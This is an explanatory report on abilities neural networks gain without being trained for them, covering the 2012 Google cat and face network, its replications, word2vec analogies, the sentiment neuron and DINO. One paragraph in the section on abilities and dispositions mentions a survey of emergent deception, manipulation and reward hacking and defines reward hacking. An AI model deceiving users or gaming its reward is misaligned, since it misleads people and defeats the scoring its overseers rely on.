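# Abilities that large neural networks gained without being trained for them, from the 2012 cat detector to 2026

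## How a network can gain an ability nobody trained it for

Large neural networks sometimes gain untargeted abilities, meaning abilities that their makers built no label, reward or training data to teach. A network that Google trained in 2012 on unlabelled video frames came to respond to cats and faces. Language models, whose basic training is guessing the next word of a text, can also translate and do sums. Researchers disagree about how such abilities arise, whether they come suddenly, and how well anyone can forecast them. Forecasting matters to developers who want to know what a model can do before they release it.

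### One sum and one network

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its units, called neurons, each take in some numbers, multiply them by weights, add up the results and pass on a single number. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The weights, along with a few similar constants, are the network's parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In an image network, programmers don't write by hand the detectors that form in the layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how early layers typically come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper ones combine these into patterns such as faces.

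A network that trains only to predict the next word might receive "17 + 25 =" and assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In the training text, the next word is "42" (treated here as one word for simplicity). The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, here the error in predicting the next word, and the loss measures how badly the network does on it. For a single guess, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is 4.6 if *p* was 1%, 0.7 if it was 50%, and 0.01 if it was 99%.

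Training starts from random weights and lowers the average loss by gradient descent. For each parameter *w*, the training program calculates how fast the loss *L* would rise if *w* grew a little, which is the gradient, and then moves *w* a small step the other way:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. With a gradient of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.003. The program updates all the parameters at once, fetches more text, and repeats the cycle over billions or trillions of examples, without any step designed to teach addition.

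A language model learns addition because doing so lowers its loss. Suppose it has learned only that a two-digit number comes next. If it gives all 90 candidates equal probability, the correct answer, "42", gets about 1%, and the loss is 4.5. If it also learns that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 ends in 2, nine candidates remain and the loss drops to 2.2. Once it gets the tens digit right as well, the loss approaches zero.

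The network could instead memorise the sums. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a large network to store. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a body of text may contain only a fraction of them. To do well on the rest, the network has to compute something that works like addition. So a next-word predictor must learn some arithmetic if its loss on unfamiliar sums is to get very low. Sums are rare in ordinary prose, though, and a small network may reduce its loss far more by learning spelling and grammar, and may never learn to carry a digit.

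A label is an answer that a person attaches to a training example, such as "cat" on a photograph. Nobody wrote "42" as a label for this network. Training on data without labels is called unsupervised learning. Text needs no labels because each word is the answer to be predicted from the words before it.

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which components called attention heads select which earlier parts of the input to use. After the equals sign in "17 + 25 =", one head might use "17" and another "25". Two training runs of the same design can produce different weights because each run has its own random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

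Researchers measure the scale of a training run in parameters, data or compute. They count compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) estimate that training the largest GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss or score to its scale. For loss on text, such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale.

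Testing whether the finished network can add requires a different kind of measure. A common method is few-shot prompting, in which the tester gives the model a handful of worked examples, such as "12 + 31 = 43" and "40 + 9 = 49", followed by a new sum, without changing the model's parameters. When the model uses those examples to do a task it wasn't separately trained for, this is called in-context learning. The tester may then score the answer by exact match, which counts it as right only if every part is right, so an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as an unrelated word.

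### What counts as untargeted

Predicting text is now only the first stage of training, called pre-training. In post-training, developers train the model further, partly on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. If they reward correct sums, arithmetic becomes a targeted ability. An ability that was untargeted in one model can therefore be targeted in its successor. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) observe in *Position* that when a model does badly in some area, developers often collect, label or synthesise data for it.

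The claim that models have abilities they were not trained for can also mean that the training data held nothing relevant to the ability. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that any ability of this kind exists. To establish one, a researcher would have to show that the training text contained no relevant passage, and no method could yet trace a given output back to the kinds and amounts of text behind it. One of their examples is ChatGPT's ability to produce plausible though often illegal chess moves, which is unsurprising given how many game transcripts the web contains. Testing a model on newly written questions does not rule out relevant training data either, since a new question can closely resemble something in that data.

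This is a good argument against abilities that come from nothing, but not against untargeted abilities, because "untargeted" describes what the developers aimed for. The web contains many sums that people wrote for shopkeeping and homework, and a model that learns addition from them has learned something its developers did not set out to teach. The definition is hard to apply in practice, though, because outsiders who cannot inspect a company's training data have to take its word that nobody added exercises on purpose.

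### How "emergent" entered machine learning

These abilities are usually called "emergent". McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, traces the word's scientific use to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1875, but machine-learning papers more often cite the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. In large collections of particles, he wrote, "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". A leading example was superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it about 30 years before they did. The essay never uses the word "emergence", which Anderson first used in print in 1981, according to McKenzie.

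A year later the physicist John Hopfield put the word in the title of a paper on neural networks, which treated memory as a collective property of many simple units. The recent usage comes more directly from Steinhardt (2022), *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, a January blog post that applied to machine learning Anderson's idea that as systems grow in quantity, their behaviour changes in kind. Steinhardt used a separate term, "phase transition", for sharp changes, and gave the specialisation of labour in growing societies as an example of an emergent change that is fairly continuous. A few months later, Wei and colleagues adapted this definition and narrowed it for language models, calling an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In their account, performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above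 it, a pattern they also called a phase transition.

Much of the literature therefore came to use "emergence" for sudden jumps rather than for new properties. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell object to this change in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). In their account of the physics, emergence means that a simpler description of the whole becomes possible and predicts its behaviour without tracking every part, as fluid dynamics does without following molecules. This doesn't require an abrupt change. They think plainer words such as "learning" and "compression" cover most of what language-model papers call emergent. However, their contrast between quartz and engineered systems comes close to the idea of an untargeted ability. Quartz turns pressure into voltage, though neither design nor selection aimed at that property, whereas engineers build or train a machine to produce a chosen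 behaviour.

### Untargeted, abrupt, surprising

Writers now use "emergent" in at least three ways. Some mean that nobody targeted the ability. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-3, which could multiply two-digit numbers without being explicitly trained to. Others mean that the ability appears abruptly as scale grows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces the term that way, while noting that critics dispute the suddenness. The word can also mean that the ability surprised the model's makers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such surprises with predictable gains from scale.

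Whether an ability is surprising depends on what people expected, so the same ability in the same network may surprise one team and not another. McKenzie therefore lists unpredictability among the subjective marks of emergence and discontinuity among the objective ones. An ability can also surprise people without appearing suddenly, if it grows steadily through several generations of models before anyone thinks to test for it.

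Whether a network was trained for an ability also doesn't determine whether the ability appears abruptly, as four cases show. One case involves BIG-bench. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) describes it as a collection of 204 test tasks that 450 researchers compiled for language models. Another case, which Wei and colleagues report, is an experiment on eight-digit addition. Researchers gave models further training to write out the intermediate steps of a sum, a method they called a scratchpad.

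| | Gradual with scale | Abrupt with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Next-word prediction itself: in the scaling laws that Wei and colleagues cite, the loss falls along a smooth curve | Eight-digit addition with a scratchpad: Wei and colleagues report that the method helps only in models of about 40 million parameters or more |
| Untargeted | Most BIG-bench tasks: Quanta Magazine reports smooth, predictable improvement as models grew | Three-digit addition from a prompt: Krakauer and colleagues give accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters |

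The lower left cell probably contains the most examples and gets the least discussion. On most BIG-bench tasks, models improved gradually at things nobody had trained them to do, and gradual improvement attracts less attention. The upper right cell holds the opposite case. The researchers trained the models on the procedure they wanted, but the procedure brought no benefit below a certain size. Above that size, the models began to benefit from writing out the steps, which is a little different from gaining the ability to add.

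Results like the three-digit sums made the word famous, but the rise in accuracy may not have been abrupt. The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, and accuracy could have risen gradually at the sizes in between. Rogers and Luccioni object to claims of sharpness in general on the same grounds, that there are too few models of intermediate size to tell.

Confusing the different meanings of "emergent" causes problems in arguments. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives several reasons why emergent abilities are notable, including that they are hard to predict from the curves of smaller models and that the trainer never explicitly specified them. Both can be true of the same ability, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If a critic shows that a jump in addition scores comes from how testers marked the answers, the model can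 still add, and it is still true that nobody set out to teach it addition.

### Abilities and dispositions

An ability is something a model can do, while a disposition is something it tends to do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) covers both under the heading of emergence. It surveys reasoning and coding, but also deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task as intended. It helps to separate abilities from dispositions when discussing deception, because a model that can write a convincing falsehood on request may have no tendency to mislead users when no one has asked it to.

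Showing what a model can do takes different evidence from showing what it tends to do. To show that a model can do three-digit addition, a tester may choose the most helpful prompt and only needs the model to solve new sums reliably with it. Failure proves less, since another prompt might have worked. To find out what a model tends to do, the tester needs to count how often the behaviour occurs under ordinary conditions. This report covers abilities, and discusses tendencies only where they affect whether a test has measured what a model can do.

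## The 2012 Google network that responded to cats and faces

In June 2012, researchers from Google and Stanford University reported that they had trained a large neural network on unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos and found single neurons in it that responded to human faces, cat faces and human bodies. News coverage concentrated on the cats, though most of the experiment concerned faces. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) tested whether a network could learn to detect a kind of object from images that nobody had labelled or selected.

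### What unsupervised learning had found before

Researchers already knew that unsupervised learning could produce edge detectors. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* treated a small patch of an image as a sum of basic patterns, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Their program adjusted the patterns to rebuild each patch accurately with only a few large coefficients at a time, which makes the code "sparse". They trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest.

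After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had turned into short bars and edges, each with its own position, direction and width. Cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to similar bars and edges. Olshausen and Field had not programmed edges in, but they thought the result was unsurprising because natural images are full of local, oriented structure. They left open whether the same approach could explain cells at later stages of vision, which respond to more complicated patterns.

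Thirteen years later, Lee, Grosse and colleagues at Stanford built a network that learned to represent whole objects, described in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009). They stacked several layers, each of which learned patterns in the output of the layer below. The bottom layer learned edges from natural scenes. They then trained two more layers on up to 100 unlabelled photographs from a single category, such as faces or elephants. The second layer learned parts of the object, and the third combined the parts.

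Lee and colleagues measured this by scoring how well individual features distinguished faces from motorbikes and cars, with 1 as a perfect score. The features of the face-trained network averaged 0.39 in the first layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. They also trained a network on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes, and its third layer sorted the images roughly by category.

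Le and colleagues objected that this still involved a degree of supervision, because the photographs were similar, aligned in the same way, and drawn from a category that somebody had chosen. Someone who collects a hundred well-framed pictures of faces has done much of a labeller's work, even without labelling any of them. The objection is weaker for the four-category mixture, though every image in it still showed one of four chosen objects.

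Most other unsupervised methods had found only edges and blobs. Le and colleagues wrote that many people seemed to believe a face detector needed labelled faces, but they suspected the real obstacle was computing time. Training was slow, so researchers used small images and networks, which may have been too small to learn anything beyond edges.

The team was also interested in the "grandmother neuron", an informal name in neuroscience for a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person or kind of thing, such as one's grandmother. Experiments had found cells in the temporal cortex that respond selectively to faces or hands, and perhaps even to specific people. If a network could develop a face neuron from unlabelled images, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together by seeing many of them, without anyone rewarding or correcting it. This is why the team examined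 neurons one at a time. Later studies took up the separate question of whether single neurons generally represent single concepts.

### The frames, the network and the machines

The team took one frame from each of 10 million randomly chosen YouTube videos. Each frame was a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, while unsupervised learning at the time typically used images of 32 by 32. To estimate how common faces were, the team ran a standard face-finding program on 100,000 small patches cut from the frames. It detected faces in fewer than 3% of them.

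The network is a block of three layers, repeated three times. Each block begins with a filtering layer, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small window of its input. In the first block, the window covers 18 by 18 pixels in three colours, so each neuron has 972 weights.

The next layer is a pooling layer. Each pooling neuron squares the outputs of a small neighbourhood of filters, adds them up and takes the square root of the sum. Suppose two neighbouring filters detect the same edge at slightly different positions and output 3 and 4. The pooling neuron outputs √(9 + 16) = 5. If the edge moves a little and the filters now output 4 and 3, the pooling neuron still outputs 5, so it responds equally to the edge in either position.

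The block ends with local contrast normalisation. This layer subtracts from each neuron's output a weighted average of its neighbours' outputs, then divides the result by a measure of how strong those outputs are. A pattern in a dim part of the image therefore produces roughly the same numbers as the same pattern in a bright part.

Many image networks are convolutional, which means they use the same filter weights at every position in the image. Le and colleagues instead gave each position its own weights, so the network could learn to tolerate changes other than shifts. This helps explain why it had about 1 billion parameters, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million.

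Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each. The team spread each copy of the network over 169 machines and ran five copies at once, each on its own fifth of the frames. The copies sent their gradients to a shared set of servers that held the current parameters. The copies did not wait for one another, so one slow machine could not hold up the whole run.

### What the training rewarded

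For each block, training adjusted two sets of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, to make this quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ ( ‖*W*₂*W*₁ᵀ*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖² + *λ* Σⱼ √(*ε* + *H*ⱼ(*W*₁ᵀ*x*ᵢ)²) )

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between an input and an attempted copy of it. Here *x*ᵢ is the input, *W*₁ᵀ*x*ᵢ is the list of filter outputs for that input, and *W*₂ turns those outputs into the copy. Minimizing this error keeps the filters informative, because an image can't be rebuilt accurately if the filters discard too much of it.

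The part after the plus sign is the sparsity term. *H*ⱼ selects the filters that pooling neuron *j* combines, and the square root gives that neuron's output. The small constant *ε* keeps the calculation stable when the output is near zero. The sum of all the pooling outputs is a penalty on activity, and *λ*, which the team set to 0.1, controls the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error.

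Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller when activity is concentrated in fewer pooling neurons. Suppose the squared filter outputs for an image add up to 25. If all the activity belongs to one pooling neuron, the penalty is √25 + √0 = 5. If it is split evenly between two, the penalty is 2 × √12.5, or about 7.1. Training therefore favours filters that leave most pooling neurons with little activity. It also tends to put filters that are active together under the same pooling neuron, which makes that neuron tolerant of small changes in the image.

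The second and third blocks had the same objective, except that they rebuilt the output of the block below instead of the pixels. The team trained all three blocks together on the sum of their objectives. Each block's objective combined essentially the same two aims that had led Olshausen and Field's model to learn edges, but the network used much larger images.

The formula has no term for faces, and Le and colleagues do not derive a face neuron from it. A plausible explanation is that the edges and curves of a face recur in roughly the same arrangement across a great many frames. A single filter high in the network that matches this arrangement can replace many separate ones, which helps with both rebuilding the input and sparsity. Coates, Karpathy and Ng made a related argument about scale in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2012). They argued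 that an object has to appear often enough for the algorithm not to treat it as clutter, and that the algorithm needs enough features for some to represent things as rare as objects.

### How the team found the face neuron

After training, the team did not know which of the network's neurons, if any, responded to faces. To find out, they assembled a test set of 37,000 images: 13,026 faces from a public collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild, and 23,974 other pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

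The team recorded every neuron's output on these images. For each neuron, they placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest output, then counted how many images it would classify correctly if an output above the threshold meant "face". They took the best of the 20 results as the neuron's accuracy and reported the most accurate neuron in the network.

That neuron classified 81.7% of the 37,000 test images correctly. Most of the images were not faces, so a program that always answered "no" would have classified 23,974 of them correctly, or 64.8%. The neuron made about 6,800 mistakes, roughly half the 13,026 that such a program would have made.

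Le and colleagues trained the network without labels, but they used labels to choose the best neuron and its threshold. Among enough neurons, some will do fairly well by luck, so the researchers ran the same search on the network before training, when its weights were random. The best neuron reached 67.0% accuracy, only about two percentage points higher than always answering "no".

They repeated the procedure for cats, with 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, and for human bodies. They chose these because cats and body parts are common on YouTube. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

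| | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best neuron, random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best linear filter | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Deep autoencoder, better of two depths | 72.3 | 71.2 | 68.3 |
| K-means clustering | 72.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Best neuron without contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
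| Best neuron in the full trained network | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

For the linear filter comparison, the team cut 100,000 random patches out of the training images, used each one as a template, and measured how closely every test image matched it. The best template reached 74.0% accuracy on faces. Without any learning, it achieved more than half of the neuron's gain over always answering "no". Faces in photographs look enough alike that one blurry patch can match many of them. Templates did much worse on cats and bodies, where more of the gain came from training.

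Deep autoencoders, which also learn to rebuild their input, and K-means, which sorts image patches into clusters, ran on 1,000 machines for three days, as the full network did. Neither matched the full network, so computing power alone doesn't explain the result.

The team then ran the face-finding program over the training frames, deleted every frame in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best neuron now reached only 72.5%, slightly below the best template. This is the strongest evidence that the original neuron became selective for faces because the training frames contained them.

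The same control makes it less likely that the neuron scored well by detecting a difference in style between photo collections. The faces came from one collection and the other pictures from another, but a network trained without faces could have picked up that difference too, and it scored well below 81.7%. Le and colleagues report this control only for faces, so the evidence about cats is weaker.

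The team tested the face neuron on ten face images that they enlarged, shrank and shifted, and on pictures of heads turning sideways. The neuron's response was robust to these changes. They also adjusted an input image step by step to find the one that would make the neuron respond most strongly, and the result was a ghostly face. The same calculation for the cat neuron produced the blurry picture of a cat that became the emblem of the experiment.

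### The cat in the newspapers

*How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), an article in The New York Times, brought the story to the public. It described a network that had "taught itself to recognize cats" and quoted Jeff Dean, one of the Google researchers, as saying, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." Other outlets repeated the remark, and some got details wrong. The headline of Smithsonian's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* changed 16,000 processor cores to 16,000 computers. In WUOT's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012), a radio interview with the Stanford professor Andrew Ng, the host said the network was trained on 10 million YouTube clips, when it was trained on 10 million still images. The work later became informally known as the "Cat Paper", according to OODA Loop's *Andrew Ng*.

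These accounts are right on the central point that nobody told the network during training which frames contained cats. But the phrase "concept of a cat" suggests much more than the team had measured. The network had no word or output that meant "cat". One of its neurons tended to have a higher value for pictures of cat faces, and people identified that neuron using a labelled test set. Dean told Markoff that the network probably had other neurons for side views of cats, which suggests that no single neuron held the whole concept.

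The cat neuron was also a weak detector. At its best threshold it misclassified about a quarter of the test images, whereas always answering "no" would have misclassified 35%. Cats gave the lowest score of the three kinds of object. These scores are for single neurons. A detector that combined many neurons might have done better, but the team did not report one for cats or faces.

Accounts also differ on how much the result surprised its makers. Markoff wrote that it surprised them, and Le and colleagues introduce the face result with the word "surprisingly". But Dean and Ng (2012) wrote in a Google blog post, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, that they had hypothesized the network "would learn to recognize common objects in those videos". They added that the cats amused them.

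These statements are compatible if the team expected some object detectors to form but did not expect one neuron to do so well. Either way, the researchers were looking for such detectors and had designed the network with them in mind. The ability still counts as untargeted, but they had hoped for it and had labelled images ready to test for it.

Ng was more cautious than the headline writers. He told Markoff that comparing the network's parameters to the brain's synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy". Le and colleagues noted that the human visual cortex has about a million times as many neurons and synapses as the network. Asked whether running existing algorithms at a larger scale would be enough, Ng said his gut feeling was that researchers did not yet have the right algorithm.

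### The "70 percent" improvement

Dean and Ng also announced a 70 percent relative improvement on a standard test of image classification. That figure comes from a different experiment, which relied heavily on labels, so it does not measure what the network learned from YouTube alone.

The team began with a network that had learned features, without labels, from both YouTube frames and ImageNet pictures. They added a classifier for each ImageNet category on top and trained the whole network on labelled ImageNet images. This is called unsupervised pretraining, because supervised training starts from weights learned without labels. For comparison, they also trained a network on the labelled images starting from random weights. The table shows the percentage of images each approach classified correctly on two versions of ImageNet.

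| | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best previous result | 16.7 | 9.3 |
| Google network, labels only | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Google network, unsupervised pretraining and then labels | 19.2 | 15.8 |

The 70 percent is the rise from 9.3% to 15.8% on the larger version. The network reached 13.6% when trained on labels alone, which accounts for about two thirds of that rise, and unsupervised pretraining added the other 2.2 percentage points. On the smaller version, the network trained only on labels fell slightly short of the previous best, and pretraining lifted it above.

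So the features learned without labels were useful for recognising objects, which testing single neurons could not have shown. An accuracy of 15.8% is still low, though random guessing among 22,000 categories would get less than 0.005%. Most of the reported gain on the larger version came from training a large network on labelled images.

### A replication on three machines

Few researchers had access to 1,000 machines for three days, which is what the 2012 network was trained on. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment with three machines. Each held four graphics processors, chips that perform many arithmetic operations at once, and fast connections linked the machines. The group collected its own 10 million YouTube thumbnails and trained a 1.8-billion-parameter network of nearly the same design in a couple of days.

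The best face neuron reached 88.2%, against 64.7% for guessing and 64.8% for the best neuron in a network with random weights. The best neuron for upper bodies reached 80.2%, and the best for cats 73.0%. The finding therefore held with different hardware, software and images. The replication was only partly independent, since Ng was an author of both papers and Le helped with the second. The Register (2013) reported that the system had developed an ability to classify objects, but the testers had again matched neurons to objects after training.

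Coates and colleagues then trained a network six times as large, with 11.2 billion parameters, on the same images, using 16 machines. To their surprise, its best neurons were less selective: 86.5% for faces, 74.5% for upper bodies and 69.4% for cats. They suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis. The test scored neurons one at a time, so it could have missed an ability spread over many neurons in the larger network. Still, these experiments give no sign of an ability appearing suddenly at some size.

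The researchers first trained the blocks of their network one after another. When they then tuned all the blocks together, the loss fell further, but the object detectors did not improve. A network can get better at rebuilding images sparsely without getting better at telling faces from other things, because it is trained only to do the rebuilding.

Face detectors did not depend on this particular design. Coates, Karpathy and Ng had used two simple clustering methods on 57 million small greyscale patches from YouTube thumbnails. They estimated that far fewer than one patch in a thousand contained a well-framed face. After three days on 30 machines, their best feature scored 86% on faces, measured by area under the precision-recall curve. A simple linear detector that they trained on labelled faces scored 77%. When they clustered whole patches without first building up from smaller pieces,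 the best feature reached only 64%. This suggests that the layered structure mattered more than the exact training objective, at least for faces.

### Labels overtake the approach

Supervised training soon proved more effective for recognising objects. Later in 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the network now known as AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. According to the abstract, the network's five best guesses did not include the correct category for 18.9% of test images, considerably better than any earlier result.

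That figure isn't comparable with the Google team's 15.8% accuracy, because choosing among 1,000 categories is much easier than choosing among 22,000. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and the Google network had a billion, but a convolutional network needs fewer because it reuses its filter weights across the image.

Google researchers Dean, Corrado and colleagues described the software behind the cat experiment in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012). They reported the best results yet on an ImageNet task with 21,000 categories, and also used the software to speed up the training of a commercial speech recogniser.

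In 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three leading figures in the field, wrote in the journal Nature that unsupervised learning had helped revive interest in deep networks but "has since been overshadowed by the successes of purely supervised learning". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber quotes the passage in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* and disputes the chronology. In his view, the shift from unsupervised to supervised training was no longer new by 2005.

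## Concepts found inside networks trained for something else, 2013 to 2021

Training on labelled images came to dominate image recognition after 2012, but researchers kept finding concepts inside networks that nobody had trained to represent them. Five examples from 2013 to 2021 are well known: relations between words, objects in photographs (in two networks), the sentiment of a review, and the outlines of objects. Only one of these networks was trained on human labels, and those labels named scenes rather than the objects found inside it.

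### Arithmetic with word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that stands for a word inside a network. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) described two simple networks, now known as word2vec, that learn word vectors from plain text. One of them, skip-gram, takes a word and predicts the words up to ten places before and after it. Training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions, so words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. Neither network is trained to solve analogies.

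Yet the vectors could answer analogy questions. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", the team computed

vector("biggest") − vector("big") + vector("small")

and looked for the word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. They measured this by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

Suppose the vector for "big" is (3, 1), "biggest" is (3, 2), "small" is (−3, 1) and "smallest" is (−3, 4). Then "biggest" − "big" + "small" is (−3, 2). The cosine between this result and "smallest" is 17 / (√13 × 5), or 0.94. The cosine with "small" is higher, at 0.96, but the procedure excludes the three words in the question, so the answer is "smallest".

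Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of 14 types, including capitals, currencies and plurals, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected word exactly. Their best skip-gram vectors, which had 1,000 numbers per word and were trained on 6 billion words, answered 65.6% correctly. Guessing from a vocabulary of a million words would score close to zero. The ability also grew gradually, as the other word2vec network's score on questions about common words rose from 13.4% with short vectors and 24 million words of training text to 50.4% with longer vectors and 783 million words.

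The most famous example, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result near "queen", came from an earlier network. By 2013 the team was designing networks to preserve such regularities. The researchers still did not train the networks to solve analogies, but they chose between designs partly by their analogy scores.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed how much the test depends on excluding the question's own words as answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was the third word of the question ("small" in the example) 93% of the time and the second word 5%. A control that ignored the relation and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word answered 70% of the plural questions correctly, because a plural usually lies close to its singular. But over all question types, the control scored about 24% and the full method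 60%, so the relation between the first two words did contribute.

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) reports a smaller but still large effect, with accuracy falling from 74% to 21% when the question's words were allowed as answers. In a much-quoted example of bias, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", the procedure could not have answered "doctor" because that word was in the question. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) argues that these failures show that the test is bad, not that the regularities are absent. The margin in Linzen's results fits this view.

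### Objects from scene labels and from sound

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network with AlexNet's design that had been trained on 2.4 million photographs. Each photograph had one of 205 scene labels, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". The labels did not identify the objects in the photographs or their locations.

For each unit, the team collected the 60 images that produced its highest outputs and masked everything outside the region that the unit responded to. They showed these fragments to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit it. In the network's last pooling layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type.

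For comparison, the team examined a network of the same design trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. Despite this training, it had fewer object detectors than the scene network and more units that responded to parts of objects. Fifteen of its units detected dogs, which fits ImageNet's many animal categories.

In *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (2016), Owens, Wu and colleagues trained a network without human labels. They took still frames from 360,000 Flickr videos and summarised a few seconds of sound around each frame in 502 numbers describing the loudness of different pitch bands and how it varied. A program sorted these summaries into 30 clusters. The network received only the frame and was trained to predict which cluster its sound belonged to.

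It was not very good at this. An extended version of the paper, *Learning Sight from Sound* (Owens, Wu and colleagues, 2017), reports an accuracy of 15.8%, compared with 6.6% for always choosing the most common cluster. Nonetheless, 91 of the 256 units in the network's top convolutional layer detected objects, meaning that the same object appeared in at least 60% of the unit's top 60 images. By the same count, the scene network had 117. Zhou and colleagues' count of 141 was higher because the two teams used different images and rules.

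### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually the next character. The network processed one byte at a time and carried forward 4,096 numbers as a running summary of the text. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. They wanted to know whether such a low-level objective could produce a high-level concept. They chose reviews because they planned to test the network on sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative.

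They then used labelled reviews to fit a simple classifier to the 4,096 numbers. By checking how much each number contributed, they found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. With a single threshold on this number, they classified 92.30% of film reviews from the website IMDB correctly. Using all 4,096 raised accuracy only to 92.88%. A strong earlier method trained on labelled reviews scored 91.87%, and the best method at the time scored 94.09%.

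The researchers had been looking for sentiment in the network, but not for a single unit that held nearly all of it. They called it an open question why the network represented sentiment so compactly. They raised the possibility that its gates, which multiply its numbers one by one, lead it to keep a concept in one place.

### Object outlines without labels

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and processes them with attention heads. It also has an extra input, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches into one summary of the image. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), Caron, Touvron and colleagues trained such networks on ImageNet photographs without their labels. Their method, DINO, is self-supervised, meaning the training program makes the target answers from the data itself.

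DINO uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from a photograph and distorts their colours. The teacher processes one large crop and the student another crop of the same photograph, and each outputs a probability for every one of *K* categories that have no preset meaning. The loss for this pair is

−Σₖ *P*ₜ(*k*) ln *P*ₛ(*k*)

where *P*ₜ is the teacher's probability and *P*ₛ the student's. Gradient descent changes only the student. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the student's, with at least 99.6% of the weight on the old values.

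The two copies could match each other simply by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this, the program subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, which stops one category from dominating. It also sharpens the teacher's probabilities, which stops them from becoming equal.

After training, the class token's attention in the last layer fell mostly on the main object in a picture and followed its boundary. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) explains how to turn this attention into an outline. Each attention head scores every patch by multiplying a vector from the class token, the query, with a vector from the patch, the key. The patches whose average score over the heads passes a threshold make up the object.

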